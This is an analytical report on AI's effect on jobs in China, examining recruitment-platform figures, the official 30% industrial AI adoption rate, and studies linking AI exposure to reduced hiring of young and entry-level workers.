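Most AI jobs involve developing applications rather than researching large models. Maimai classed 61% of its AI postings from January to July 2026 as application development, 25% as underlying technology and 14% as using AI to improve business operations, according to 每经网's *脉脉报告揭AI人才争夺战* (2026). The most sought-after application developers were those who build AI agents. Maimai's chief executive, Lin Fan, said that most companies did not need the model researchers who earn ten million yuan a year.

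Pay differs greatly between the two platforms:

| Type of job | Platform | Average advertised monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| All AI jobs in the "new economy" | Maimai | 63,160 yuan |
| AI jobs in operations | Maimai | 48,120 yuan |
| AI jobs in sales | Maimai | 42,817 yuan |
| AI engineers in aerospace and shipbuilding | Zhaopin | 22,787 yuan |
| AI engineers in new energy | Zhaopin | 22,594 yuan |
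| AI product managers in pharmaceuticals | Zhaopin | 21,048 yuan |

Maimai's figures reflect hiring by leading technology companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and Ant Group, so they are a poor guide to what a typical AI worker earns.

AI firms also recruit for jobs that are not specific to AI, according to Zhaopin's breakdown of their vacancies. Mechanical and manufacturing engineers made up 6.8% of openings, software developers 6.2% and AI engineers 6.1%. Sales, finance and personnel jobs were among the 15 most common types.

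Data labelling, which means preparing the examples that AI models learn from, is open to a wider range of people. Zhaopin's postings for labellers and AI trainers rose by 30.3%. Applicants for labelling jobs came from customer service, quality inspection, clerical work and content moderation. Chinese language and literature was among their ten most common degree subjects.

Employers ask much more of new graduates for technical jobs than for non-technical ones. In advertisements for new graduates on Maimai, employers hiring for technical jobs often asked for experience with AI tools, a master's degree or doctorate, and completed projects, according to 扬子晚报's *脉脉发布最新校招数据* (2026). They mentioned these requirements far more often than a degree from a prestigious university. For non-technical jobs, the most common requirement was a bachelor's degree.

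### New occupations

The human resources ministry recognised AI engineering technicians as an occupation in 2019 and AI trainers, whose work includes preparing data and testing AI products, in 2020. 人力资源社会保障部、工业和信息化部's *人工智能工程技术人员国家职业技术技能标准（2021年版）* (2021), the national standard for the technicians, sets junior, intermediate and senior grades. Between 2021 and 2025 the ministry recognised 72 more occupations, over 20 of them related to AI. The occupations it proposed in May 2025 included testers of generative AI systems and producers of AI animation.

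Recognising a new occupation allows local governments to certify skills and subsidise training. It does not create jobs, although state media often quote an estimate that each new occupation will soon employ 300,000 to 500,000 people. Xinhua's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026) attributes this estimate to unnamed experts, while China Services Info's *AI reshaping how people work create collaborate* attributes it to the ministry.

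Applying the estimate to 20 AI occupations gives 6 to 10 million jobs. If 6 million people worked in the core industry, its revenue would be 200,000 yuan per worker, less than the roughly 270,000 yuan a year that Zhaopin reports for AI engineers. Most of these people would therefore have to work in other industries, and many would be doing an existing job under a new title.

Some of the new jobs are also better suited to experienced workers. Companies that run driverless taxis hire people to monitor the cars remotely and intervene when necessary, and many of their job advertisements give priority to former taxi, bus and ride-hailing drivers. Zhang Chao, a remote operator in Beijing, used to manage a car leasing business.

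### The 789% rise in AI postings

In its report on the guidelines, Xinhua cited a 789.47% rise in new AI job postings on Maimai from January to July 2026. The figure covers only postings on Maimai in what the platform calls the new economy.

The growth in AI postings also started from a low base. AI jobs made up 32.62% of new-economy postings in those months, according to 观点新媒体's *脉脉人才智库发布AI人才流动报告 前7月新发AI岗位量增近8倍* (2026). If the total number of postings was unchanged, their share a year earlier was under 4%.

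Part of the rise may come from relabelling. Maimai counts sales and personnel jobs that involve AI as AI jobs, and Lin expects technology companies to hire almost only "AI talent" in 2027. As more employers ask for AI skills, ordinary vacancies become AI vacancies without any increase in hiring.

Suppose firms advertise 1,000 jobs on a platform in each of two years, and the number of AI jobs among them rises from 37 to 329, an increase of 789%. Of the 292 additional AI postings, 200 are for existing kinds of software and sales work that now require AI skills, 50 are repeat advertisements for jobs that firms could not fill, and only 42 are for new kinds of work.

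Zhaopin recorded much slower growth than Maimai. 张 and 应 (2026) reported in *AI发展迈上快车道 上半年相关招聘职位同比增长超10%* that openings in the AI industry rose by 10.6% in the first half of 2026 and the number of applicants by 10.5%. The number of firms recruiting rose by 24.8%, so the average firm advertised about 11% fewer jobs. Zhaopin counts jobs of every kind at AI firms, whereas Maimai counts AI jobs across the new economy, which explains some of the difference. The 10.6% figure is the better guide to the industry's total demand for workers.

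Openings for AI product managers on Zhaopin grew by 87.7% and demand for agent developers by 244%, but openings for AI engineers, a much more established job, grew by only 19.3%.

### Openings for new graduates

AI jobs made up 37.56% of Maimai's new graduate postings from January to May 2026, up from 26.41% in 2025. This is the AI share of graduate jobs, and the share of AI jobs open to graduates could be far lower. If g is the share of all postings that are open to new graduates, then roughly:

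share of AI postings open to graduates = 37.56% × g ÷ 32.62% = 1.15 × g

If 10% of postings are open to graduates, for example, the figure for AI postings is about 11.5%. The true value of g is unknown, and the two percentages cover slightly different months and possibly different industries. Still, based on the formula, AI jobs on Maimai appear to be at least as open to new graduates as other jobs there.

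Data from another recruitment platform, Liepin, are less encouraging. A report by Liepin and Tsinghua University found that demand for AI workers had shifted towards middle and senior levels since the third quarter of 2025, according to 智东西's *AI智能体人才需求增速40%，中高层人才需求集中爆发！猎聘、清华联手发AI报告* (2026). This suggests that experienced workers are getting a growing share of the new jobs, though graduate openings may still be growing too.

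The total number of graduate postings on Maimai grew by only 3.56% in a year when the graduating class grew by about 4%. AI postings for graduates grew by 47.3%. For every 1,000 graduate postings in 2025, the number of AI postings rose from 264 to 389 a year later, while the number of other postings fell from 736 to 647.

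## What AI use in 30% of industrial enterprises means

Far more Chinese firms use AI than sell it, so its effect on jobs depends mostly on the firms that use it. According to the best-known official figure, more than 30% of manufacturing firms with annual main business revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The figure does not measure how much work AI does in those firms, and it leaves out the service industries where many graduates look for jobs.

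### The minister's statement

The industry minister, Li Lecheng, gave the figure to reporters on 5 March 2026, the opening day of the national legislature's annual session. China Electronics News (2026) reported the next day that the "application penetration rate" (应用普及率) of AI technology among above-scale manufacturers exceeded 30%. Li said that AI had greatly improved design, production and quality inspection, but did not explain how the ministry had measured the rate.

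Xinhua's English report kept both the revenue threshold and the word "manufacturing", but other outlets changed one or the other. CGTN's *MIIT minister* (2026) applied the rate to "manufacturing firms" in general, and RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026) applied it to "large-scale industrial enterprises". In July a ministry official, Wang Weiming, again put the rate above 30%, this time for "major large and medium-sized enterprises", according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Wang may have been repeating the year-end figure.

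Calling these firms "large" is misleading, because a factory with revenue of 500,000 yuan per worker needs only 40 workers to pass the threshold. China has roughly half a million above-scale industrial firms, which employ about two-thirds of industrial company workers. Most are manufacturers, and 30% of those manufacturers is around 140,000 firms. The figure leaves out several million smaller manufacturers, as well as mines, utilities and every service company.

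Replacing "manufacturing" with "industrial" makes little difference, since mines and utilities are a small part of the total. Dropping the size threshold matters much more. If one manufacturer in eight is above-scale and 10% of the smaller ones use AI, the rate for all manufacturers is 12.5%, not 30%.

### What counts as using AI

The ministry may have based the 30% figure on firms' own assessments. In 2022 Jiangsu's industry department asked all above-scale industrial firms in the province to rate their digitalisation on a national platform, according to its notice *关于开展全省规模以上工业企业两化融合及数字化转型重点指标评估工作的通知*. The platform compiles yearly results for each province and the whole country, so it is a plausible source for the figure, but neither the notice nor Li's statement links the two.

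The NBS also collects data on AI use through a yearly form, reproduced in the Beijing statistics bureau's *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026). Firms had until 16 March 2026 to submit their answers for 2025, so the results cannot be the basis of the figure Li announced on 5 March, but the form shows how official statisticians define AI use. Firms tick the technologies they have, such as image recognition, text generation or machine learning, and what they use them for. The listed uses include sorting out defective products, forecasting sales, planning delivery routes, translating documents and screening job applicants.

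A clothing factory that uses AI to translate emails to foreign buyers can report AI use on the questionnaire, and so can a screen maker whose cameras use AI to check every panel. No question covers how many workers use AI or for how many hours. The Beijing bureau does not publish the results.

Local definitions can be looser still. Jiangsu's *江苏省制造业领域人工智能技术场景应用自评测参考* (2026), a guide for factories rating their own use of AI, has three levels. In product design, the lowest level includes introducing design-aid software, which engineers used long before the current AI boom. Officials consider the ratings when they select "smart factories", which gives firms a reason to rate themselves generously.

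### Adoption and working hours

An invented example shows how far adoption can differ from use. Suppose that 100 factories employ 200 people each and that 30 of the factories use AI. In each of the 30, AI touches all the work of 20 people, or 10% of working hours. Across the 100 factories, it touches:

0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of working hours

If AI cuts the time this work takes by a quarter, the factories need 0.75% fewer hours for the same output, equivalent to 150 of their 20,000 jobs.

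| Change | Firms using AI | Working hours AI touches |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 3% |
| Another 30 factories adopt AI, for 1% of their hours | 60% | 3.3% |
| The original 30 factories extend AI to 40% of their hours | 30% | 12% |

In the second row, adoption doubles with hardly any effect on work. In the third row, AI affects four times as many hours while the adoption rate stays the same. The calculation also assumes that adopters are of average size. If larger firms adopt first and the 30 adopters employ 60% of all workers, the starting share is 6%.

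### How deep the use goes

The most advanced factories use AI widely. At a briefing in January 2026, the industry ministry said that the 15 factories it had chosen as national models used AI in more than 70% of "business scenarios" (types of task such as scheduling or inspection). *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026), a record of the briefing in China Electronics News, reports that their productivity had risen by an average of 29% and their defect rate had fallen by 47%. These gains came from modernising whole factories, so AI accounts for only part of them.

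Even leading firms use AI mainly for separate tasks. The research institute CAICT estimates in *工业智能创新发展报告（2026年）* (2026) that AI covers 45% to 70% of scenarios at such firms, mostly in quality inspection and in predicting the results of production processes. It has not yet changed how they organise production as a whole, which CAICT attributes partly to old equipment, closed control systems and incompatible data. *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications* (Zhu, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, also describes industrial adoption as being at an early stage and names data and engineering as the main constraints.

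Using AI for a single task can still affect many jobs. BOE, which makes display panels, used to need an average of 36 inspection engineers a day, across three shifts, on each production line. It introduced software that finds and classifies defects, then traces their causes. According to CAICT, line efficiency rose by 56%, defects fell by 75%, and the number of operators in inspection and repair fell by more than 60%. If the same cut applied to the 36 engineers, each line would need about 22 fewer. CAICT chose the case as a model, so most factories probably achieve less.

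The NBS's survey team in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, questioned 200 manufacturers of all sizes. According to 魏's *智赋制造 提质升级* (2026), 44% had used AI to cut costs, saving an average of 7.1%. If the others saved nothing, the average saving across all the firms was about 3%. About one in ten of those that cut costs saved more than 20%. The team did not report how much of the saving came from employing fewer people. Hefei is a centre of the AI industry and home to the speech technology company iFlytek, so its factories probably use AI more than most.

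National figures on AI use by sector and company size are scarce. PolicyCN's *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* describes an official list of 151 typical cases from 2025, mostly in electronics, cars and steel. State-owned companies and industry leaders such as Huawei and the battery maker CATL dominate current use. Officials picked the cases as examples, so the list is a poor guide to whether or how an ordinary supplier uses AI.

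Many more firms have digital systems that can support AI. By December 2025, 89.6% of major industrial firms had carried out some digital upgrading, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). Cars, shipbuilding and electronics were ahead of other industries. If "major" means above-scale here, most of these firms had digital equipment or software but no AI. Adoption could therefore rise quickly, especially if software suppliers add AI features to products that factories already use.

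### Robots are a separate measure

Robot numbers are a poor measure of AI use because many industrial robots repeat programmed movements without AI, and a factory can use AI for scheduling without owning a robot. China's output of industrial robots rose by 28% in 2025, according to *工业和信息化领域对经济增长贡献超四成* (2026), a People's Daily report, and by 29.1% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to 中国网. These figures include exports and don't measure how many robots Chinese factories use.

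Humanoid robots depend heavily on AI, but there were few of them in 2026. UBTech, a leading maker, aimed for the capacity to make around 10,000 that year. Yao Maoqing, an executive at its rival AgiBot, told China Electronics News that the biggest obstacle to putting them to work was a severe shortage of data from real workplaces.

### Comparison with the United States and the EU

Between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The lower US rate does not show that Chinese factories are ahead, because the US survey represents businesses across the economy, including many small ones, while the Chinese figure covers only manufacturers above a revenue threshold. US rates were higher among larger firms and among firms in information and finance.

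The EU figure is somewhat closer in coverage, though it includes service firms. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20% of firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025. The NBS's own form lists almost the same AI technologies as Eurostat's survey, so its results may allow a better comparison if the NBS publishes them. For now, the gap between 30% and 20% could come entirely from differences in which firms the figures cover and what they count as AI.

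### Policies that push adoption

The State Council's AI Plus initiative aims for the penetration rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Li used the same Chinese term, "penetration rate", for the 30% figure, but the targets do not refer to the share of manufacturers that use AI, so they do not require factory adoption to more than double by 2027.

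The main policy for factories is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other central bodies completed it on 25 December 2025, and MIIT posted it online on 7 January 2026. By 2027 they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. They also plan 1,000 advanced industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 widely used applications and 1,000 model enterprises. None of these targets is a share of firms or workers.

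The opinions encourage state-owned companies to try out AI first, and encourage local governments to give firms vouchers for computing power and AI models. Smaller firms are to get help copying what works elsewhere. Li described adopting AI in manufacturing as a compulsory exam question.

Local governments have also set targets. Shanghai's plan of August 2025, *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案*, aims to bring AI or other "intelligent" applications to 3,000 manufacturers within three years. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026) describes a plan to assess every above-scale industrial firm in the province by 2027. Such targets will probably raise the adoption rate, both because firms will buy more AI and because officials will find and record more of the AI that firms already have.

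The opinions also call for a system of indicators to monitor how industry applies AI, which suggests the ministry did not yet have a satisfactory one two months before Li announced the 30% figure.

At the January briefing, a reporter asked how the government would balance innovation with possible job losses. The vice-minister, Zhang Yunming, replied that restructuring jobs did not mean eliminating them, and promised more training in AI skills. Zhang pointed to earlier technological revolutions but gave no estimate of how many factory jobs AI would change.

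### Graduates and office work

AI adoption in factories affects graduates mostly indirectly. Many inspection and machine-operating jobs do not require a degree, so when AI takes over those tasks, migrant workers and young people from vocational schools are likely to be affected first. Graduates who want to work in a bank, a media company or the civil service may notice no difference.

However, manufacturers also have offices. Zhou Yunjie, head of the appliance maker Haier, said companies were using AI mainly in manufacturing, research and development, sales, procurement and services, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Graduates often work in these areas, apart from manufacturing itself.

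The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions push firms further in this direction by advising them to start with business management and with research and design, then extend AI to testing and production in stages. They suggest using AI to process orders, forecast sales and support decisions on finance and personnel. If firms follow this advice, AI will reach many office jobs in manufacturing before it reaches most of the production line.

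Despite their title, the opinions also cover software companies. They promote AI agents for programming and testing, and a shift from "human-dominated" software development to work shared with AI. These changes are much more directly relevant to computer science graduates than inspection cameras are.

### AI use in services

There is no official AI adoption rate for services to compare with the 30% for industrial enterprises. The NBS form covers larger firms in retail, hotels, property and other services, and Beijing added a version for banks and insurers for 2025. Neither set of results is public.

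Indirect evidence suggests that large language models are more common outside factories. Manufacturing's share of recorded applications of these models rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). About three-quarters of that year's applications were in other parts of the economy. The figures count applications rather than firms, and a chatbot for a few employees may count as much as a system that serves a whole bank.

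李's *当AI“穿上”白大褂* (2026) reports that half of the medical institutions an NBS team surveyed in the eastern city of Qingdao had introduced AI products. All of the adopters used AI to support diagnosis, 60% used it to question patients or direct them to the right department, and 20% used it to organise medical records. The team did not give the number of institutions, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as ten.

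In one district of Qingdao, centres for AI-assisted diagnosis serve 30 public hospitals. Doctors there used to take 30 to 50 minutes to read a scan and now take five to eight. A hospital that saves this much time on skilled work counts as one adopter, the same as one with only a chatbot for booking appointments. The survey team did not report whether the hospitals were hiring fewer doctors or treating more patients.

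## Whether AI is raising youth unemployment

AI is probably reducing the hiring of beginners in some Chinese office jobs, but it seems to explain only a small part of youth unemployment. If AI were a major cause, hiring should have fallen most in occupations where AI can do much of the work and, within those occupations, most for people without experience. Youth unemployment should also have risen as firms adopted AI. Chinese data support the predicted difference between occupations fairly well, the difference between beginners and experienced workers less firmly, and the rise in unemployment with AI adoption only in part.

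### How AI can remove and create jobs for beginners

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe work as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines, whichever do them more cheaply. In this framework, a new technology affects employment in three ways. It displaces people from the tasks it takes over. It lowers costs, so firms can cut prices, sell more and hire people for the remaining tasks. It also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as training AI models or checking what they produce. Employment falls only if displacement outweighs the other two effects, so the theory alone doesn't predict whether AI will raise unemployment.

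Beginners are more at risk than experienced colleagues because firms often give them the routine parts of a job, such as first drafts, data entry and simple code. Suppose a consultancy has 20 staff who each work 40 hours a week and together produce 100 reports in that time. Each report takes four hours of drafting by a beginner and four hours of analysis and checking by an experienced colleague. AI then cuts the drafting to two hours.

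| Situation | Beginners needed | Experienced staff needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reports, no AI | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 reports, with AI | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 133 reports, with AI | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 200 reports, with AI | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Sales have to grow by a third to restore total employment, but double before the firm needs ten beginners again. Overall employment can therefore recover while young people still find fewer openings. If experienced staff use AI to write the drafts themselves, the firm may need no beginners, however much it sells.

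### Hiring in exposed occupations

Most studies give each occupation a score for AI exposure, an estimate of how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. They then check whether hiring fell more in occupations with higher scores. A report by Peking University and the recruitment site Zhaopin found that it did in China between 2022 and 2024, according to Li (2025) in China Daily. Editing and translation scored 0.89, compared with 0.68 for human resources, administration, finance and legal work. A simple correlation cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other things that hurt office jobs in those years, such as the property slump.

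*生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化* (He and Li, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of AI using 7,339 Zhaopin job advertisements from 2022 and 2023. It compares how many people each advertisement sought before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The number fell by about 13% for each extra unit of exposure (slightly more than one standard deviation). The fall was about 20% in routine occupations and 7% in others. There was a clear fall in clerical and information-processing work, but no significant change in manual work or in jobs built on negotiation or complex decisions.

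The 13% is a difference between occupations, so it does not mean that AI cut Chinese hiring by 13%. The difference may also partly reflect the end of China's strict Covid controls in December 2022, the month in which He and Li's "after" period begins. Restaurants, shops and other face-to-face businesses, where AI exposure is low, had good reason to recruit more once the controls ended. He and Li found no difference in trends before that month, but this cannot rule out a second shock that arrived at the same time. An immediate effect of AI on hiring is also less plausible because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and the first Chinese rivals appeared only in 2023.

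Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, used data from the same platform and found that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had no significant effect on hiring. They studied more than 550,000 job advertisements by listed companies from January 2022 to March 2024, a period that covers only the first year of Chinese models. They measured each occupation's share of all hiring, so they could not have detected a fall that affected all occupations equally. The share did rise in occupations where people and AI work well together. Listed companies are also larger than most employers, and the authors caution that their results may not apply to the rest of the labour market.

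The largest study covers a much longer period of AI use. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, collected 752.6 million advertisements from five recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. For 962 occupations on the two largest platforms, they compared each occupation's share of advertisements in late 2023 with its share in January to April 2026. The result was a slope of −1.33 between exposure and the logarithm of the share:

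change in log share = constant − 1.33 × exposure

An occupation that scores 0.1 higher on the exposure scale, which runs from 0 to 1, therefore lost about 12% more of its share, on average. Accountants score about 0.49 and food delivery riders about 0.15, which implies that an occupation with the accountants' score lost about 36% of its share relative to one with the riders' score. But the correlation is only −0.25, so exposure accounts for roughly 6% of the variation between occupations.

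The share of advertised jobs that are office jobs can also fall without any loss of jobs, if employers advertise the same number of them and more delivery and care work. Chen and colleagues warn that an economic downturn could explain their result as well as AI could, partly because sales jobs were among those that shrank most. They found that the average AI exposure of advertised work fell on all three platforms with the most consistent data, even when they left out property, construction and software. This makes it less likely that a slump in those industries caused the whole change, but generally weak demand for office services remains a possible explanation.

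Another of their findings is harder to explain by AI. If AI were taking over tasks one at a time, employers should have dropped those tasks from their advertisements, but Chen and colleagues found no such tendency within the occupations that survived. Instead, the exposed occupations became a smaller part of hiring. In advertisements for routine jobs, He and Li did find slightly fewer words for replaceable tasks, but the change was only about 0.3 percentage points for each unit of exposure.

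ShanghaiTech University (上海科技大学) used an earlier version of the same database for a report in July 2026, and Chen Qin worked on both studies, so they are not independent evidence. The report compares exposed occupations with on-site jobs that AI can hardly do. According to Yicai's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026), the shortfall in advertisements for exposed occupations was 2.6% in 2024, 30.1% in 2025 and 16.9% in early 2026. On-site and office jobs can respond differently to the same downturn, so the comparison does not justify the summary's treatment of these shortfalls as effects of AI with the business cycle removed. The full report, by contrast, calls its evidence descriptive and warns against extending it to national employment.

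The summary also states that the proportion of work that language models could do stayed between 35% and 42%, and concludes that the models' abilities had not changed drastically. The data cannot support that conclusion because the researchers scored all the tasks once, with a single model. The proportion could therefore change only when the mix of advertised jobs changed.

Occupations with similar exposure to AI can also fare differently. Telephone customer service and Java programming both score highly on exposure, but Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But ‘Job Disappearance’ Is False Proposition* (2026) reports that only customer service is shrinking steadily. A chatbot can handle scripts and standard questions on its own, while programmers still design systems and fix failures. The task framework predicts this difference because programmers have other tasks to move to.

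Signs of job creation are weaker. He and Li found that, for non-routine work, each extra unit of exposure made an advertisement about two percentage points more likely to be for an officially new occupation. ShanghaiTech found very few new job titles between 2023 and 2026. Growth came mainly from existing occupations with wider duties, such as production engineers who also handle quality control and reporting. Employers may be creating such work, but it suits people who already know several parts of a business.

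### Beginners and experienced workers

He and Li's study comes closest to comparing beginners with experienced workers in the same occupation. In routine occupations, an extra unit of exposure reduced the number of people employers sought by about 22% for jobs requiring less than a year's experience, but had an effect close to zero for jobs requiring more. Non-routine jobs showed the same pattern, but the reduction for beginners was only about 5%.

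That is a large difference, but the study has two weaknesses on this point. He and Li left out campus recruitment and internships, which is how Chinese graduates usually find their first job. Their published estimates also include no separate term for pre-existing differences in experience requirements between exposed and other occupations, so part of the gap between beginners and experienced workers could predate ChatGPT.

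ShanghaiTech's more recent data point the same way. A more negative number in this table means that hiring fell more steeply as exposure rose.

| Type of job advertised | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1–3 years' experience | −0.25 |
| 5–10 years' experience | −0.05 |
| Vocational college or less | −0.23 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.16 |
| Master's degree | −0.11 |
| Monthly pay of 5,000–8,000 yuan | −0.31 |

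Above 12,000 yuan a month the slope turned positive, so employers were seeking more well-paid people in exposed work. The slopes are evidently on a different scale from the −1.33 in Chen and colleagues' study. In the summary, "newcomers" are people with one to three years' experience, but most new graduates can't get a job that requires a year's experience. The summary gives no figure for jobs that require no experience.

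The education results also suggest that vocational college graduates, who often apply for clerical and customer service jobs, are worse off than university graduates, who are commonly seen as the main group affected by AI. Other research from Peking University found that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, reduced mid-skill openings while high-skill and low-skill ones grew, according to Caixin's *Beware AI’s Dumbbell Effect on Jobs* (2025).

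AI can also hurt beginners by making employers more demanding. Liao and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI raised required education by 0.3 years and required experience by 0.1 years, or about five weeks. Advertised pay rose by about 330 yuan a month. These changes are small, and employers with plenty of applicants can raise their requirements even without AI.

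Zhang Dandan, the Peking University economist who estimated hidden youth unemployment in 2023, told Caixin in June 2026 that firms were responding to AI mainly by hiring fewer people for entry-level jobs. According to Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), firms preferred this to dismissing staff, and many people who lost their jobs soon found others. This would explain how AI could affect young people while overall unemployment stayed stable. However, a hiring freeze caused by weak demand would look the same.

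A limitation of almost all these studies is that they score exposure to AI by occupation, so a trainee accountant and a finance director get the same score. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) instead scored individual job advertisements and found that senior jobs were more exposed than junior ones. If hiring still falls more for juniors, the reason can't simply be that AI can do more of their tasks. More likely, AI replaces much of what beginners do but helps senior staff do more.

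### Firms that adopt AI and the earlier experience with robots

Studies that compare firms measure AI use more directly, though firms do not adopt AI at random. Chen Shu, Han Qing and Zhang Bochao (2025) found that Chinese firms with more advanced AI sought more people for non-routine jobs and fewer for routine ones. The effects were strongest in manufacturing, high-tech industries and non-state companies. They completed the paper before AI agents came into wide use, so it mostly reflects earlier, more limited systems.

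Liu, Zhang and Tian (2025) found that AI together with flexible workers, who they define to include student interns, part-timers, temporary staff and outsourced labour, could replace full-time staff on simple tasks. Young people could then get another internship or a short contract where they might once have got a permanent job, and the unemployment rate would not show this change.

The consultancy PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) gives more encouraging figures. The number of staff grew by 52% at the companies most exposed to AI and by 36% at the least exposed. The companies are from around the world, and successful software firms may grow quickly for reasons largely unrelated to AI's effect on jobs. The figures also do not show how many of the recruits were young.

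The best evidence that automation can reduce employment in China comes from industrial robots. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2025), in *How do Workers Adjust to Robots*, followed Chinese households over time and compared workers with different exposure to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 7%, hourly earnings by 8% and participation in the labour force by 1%. People who stayed employed worked 8% more hours.

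These losses were substantial even though the economy was growing much faster than in 2026, so growth does not automatically make up for displacement. But they fell mainly on less educated workers and were larger among men and among middle-aged and older people. Language models affect office work and, on the Chinese evidence, seem to affect beginners more. The robot results therefore show that displacement is possible, but not how large it will be for young people now.

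### Young workers in the United States

The best-known foreign study uses payroll records, which reveal actual employment rather than advertisements. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Young workers in exposed occupations were therefore 19% below where they would have been if they had kept pace:

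1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, and was largest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to work alongside it. The gap may exist because AI replaces the written, teachable knowledge graduates bring from university more easily than the practical judgement that comes with experience.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, and a later version reported 16%. Those estimates adjusted for changes at individual firms, but the 19% figure does not, so comparing the three overstates how fast the gap grew. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. It still widened as AI agents spread, which is some evidence for an AI effect.

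Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that employment in exposed and other occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. They also report that the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and that it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They found no widespread job losses, since total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

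Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York are more doubtful. They showed on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI began to fall behind before 2022, with no clear further break in the trend after ChatGPT appeared. The gap stabilised after 2023, when growing use of AI should have widened it. This objection is strong for advertisements, but it does not refute the payroll evidence, in which the gap for young workers kept growing. A study by Harvard researchers, described by Caixin, likewise found that American firms using generative AI hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing them, and promoted more of those they already had.

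American results may not apply to China, where the graduating class is growing, property has slumped and different AI models are in use. But they show that the pattern Zhang Dandan describes can appear in an economy without those conditions.

### Whether the timing fits

AI cannot have started China's youth unemployment problem, though it may have added to it later. Youth unemployment reached its highest published rate in June 2023, when few firms were using language models. Another indicator of hiring, the employment component of the official survey of manufacturing purchasing managers, had been shrinking since March 2023, according to *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads*.

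Adoption seems to have accelerated in 2025. The research firm IDC found that the share of industrial enterprises using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, PBS reported. These figures are not comparable with the official adoption rate of over 30%.

| Year | Industrial firms using AI models and agents (IDC) | Shortfall in advertisements for exposed jobs (ShanghaiTech) | Average youth unemployment, January to October |
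|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9.6% | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| 2025 | 47.5% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| 2026 | n/a | 16.9% (January to April) | 16.8% |

All three measures rose in 2025, as would be expected if AI was hurting young jobseekers. The pattern weakened in 2026, when AI kept spreading but the shortfall in advertisements nearly halved and youth unemployment hardly changed. ShanghaiTech attributes this to firms panicking in 2025, cutting more jobs than AI could replace, and then resuming some hiring. That is possible, but a cyclical dip in office recruitment followed by a partial recovery would produce the same numbers.

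If AI had caused the entire rise in youth unemployment since 2024, it would account for one percentage point of a rate of almost 17%. Its effect could be larger, because youth unemployment might have fallen without AI and the rate excludes people who have given up looking for work. But AI would have to have offset a large improvement elsewhere to account for much more than a point, and such an improvement seems unlikely given slowing growth and a larger graduating class.

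Job losses in exposed occupations can raise unemployment by less than the number of jobs lost, because some people find other work. Suppose 100 young people are in the labour force and 84 have jobs, as in 2024, and a quarter of those jobs, or 21, are in exposed occupations. If China had the American shortfall of 19%, about four of these jobs would disappear. Unemployment would rise from 16% to 20% if none of the four people found other work, and to 17% if three did. The actual rise of one point fits either a much smaller effect than in the United States or a similar one in which most people took other jobs. A would-be copywriter who delivers food counts as employed, even if AI is the reason that person couldn't find copywriting work.

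### Software, translation and short dramas

Individual cases strongly suggest that AI is displacing some Chinese workers. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, told the Associated Press that his boss had asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks after that question, the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. Fei thought AI could do most of a mid-level programmer's work. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, said pay in the industry had fallen by more than half over several years. Du has found extra work training an AI model to translate, but that work may not last once the model is good enough.

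Managers at an educational animation company laid off about half of its 13 scriptwriters. Wang Zhicheng, who had used AI there for brainstorming and fact-checking, then resigned and set up a studio. Wang found AI-written scripts repetitive and formulaic, so managers may cut staff before AI can do the work as well.

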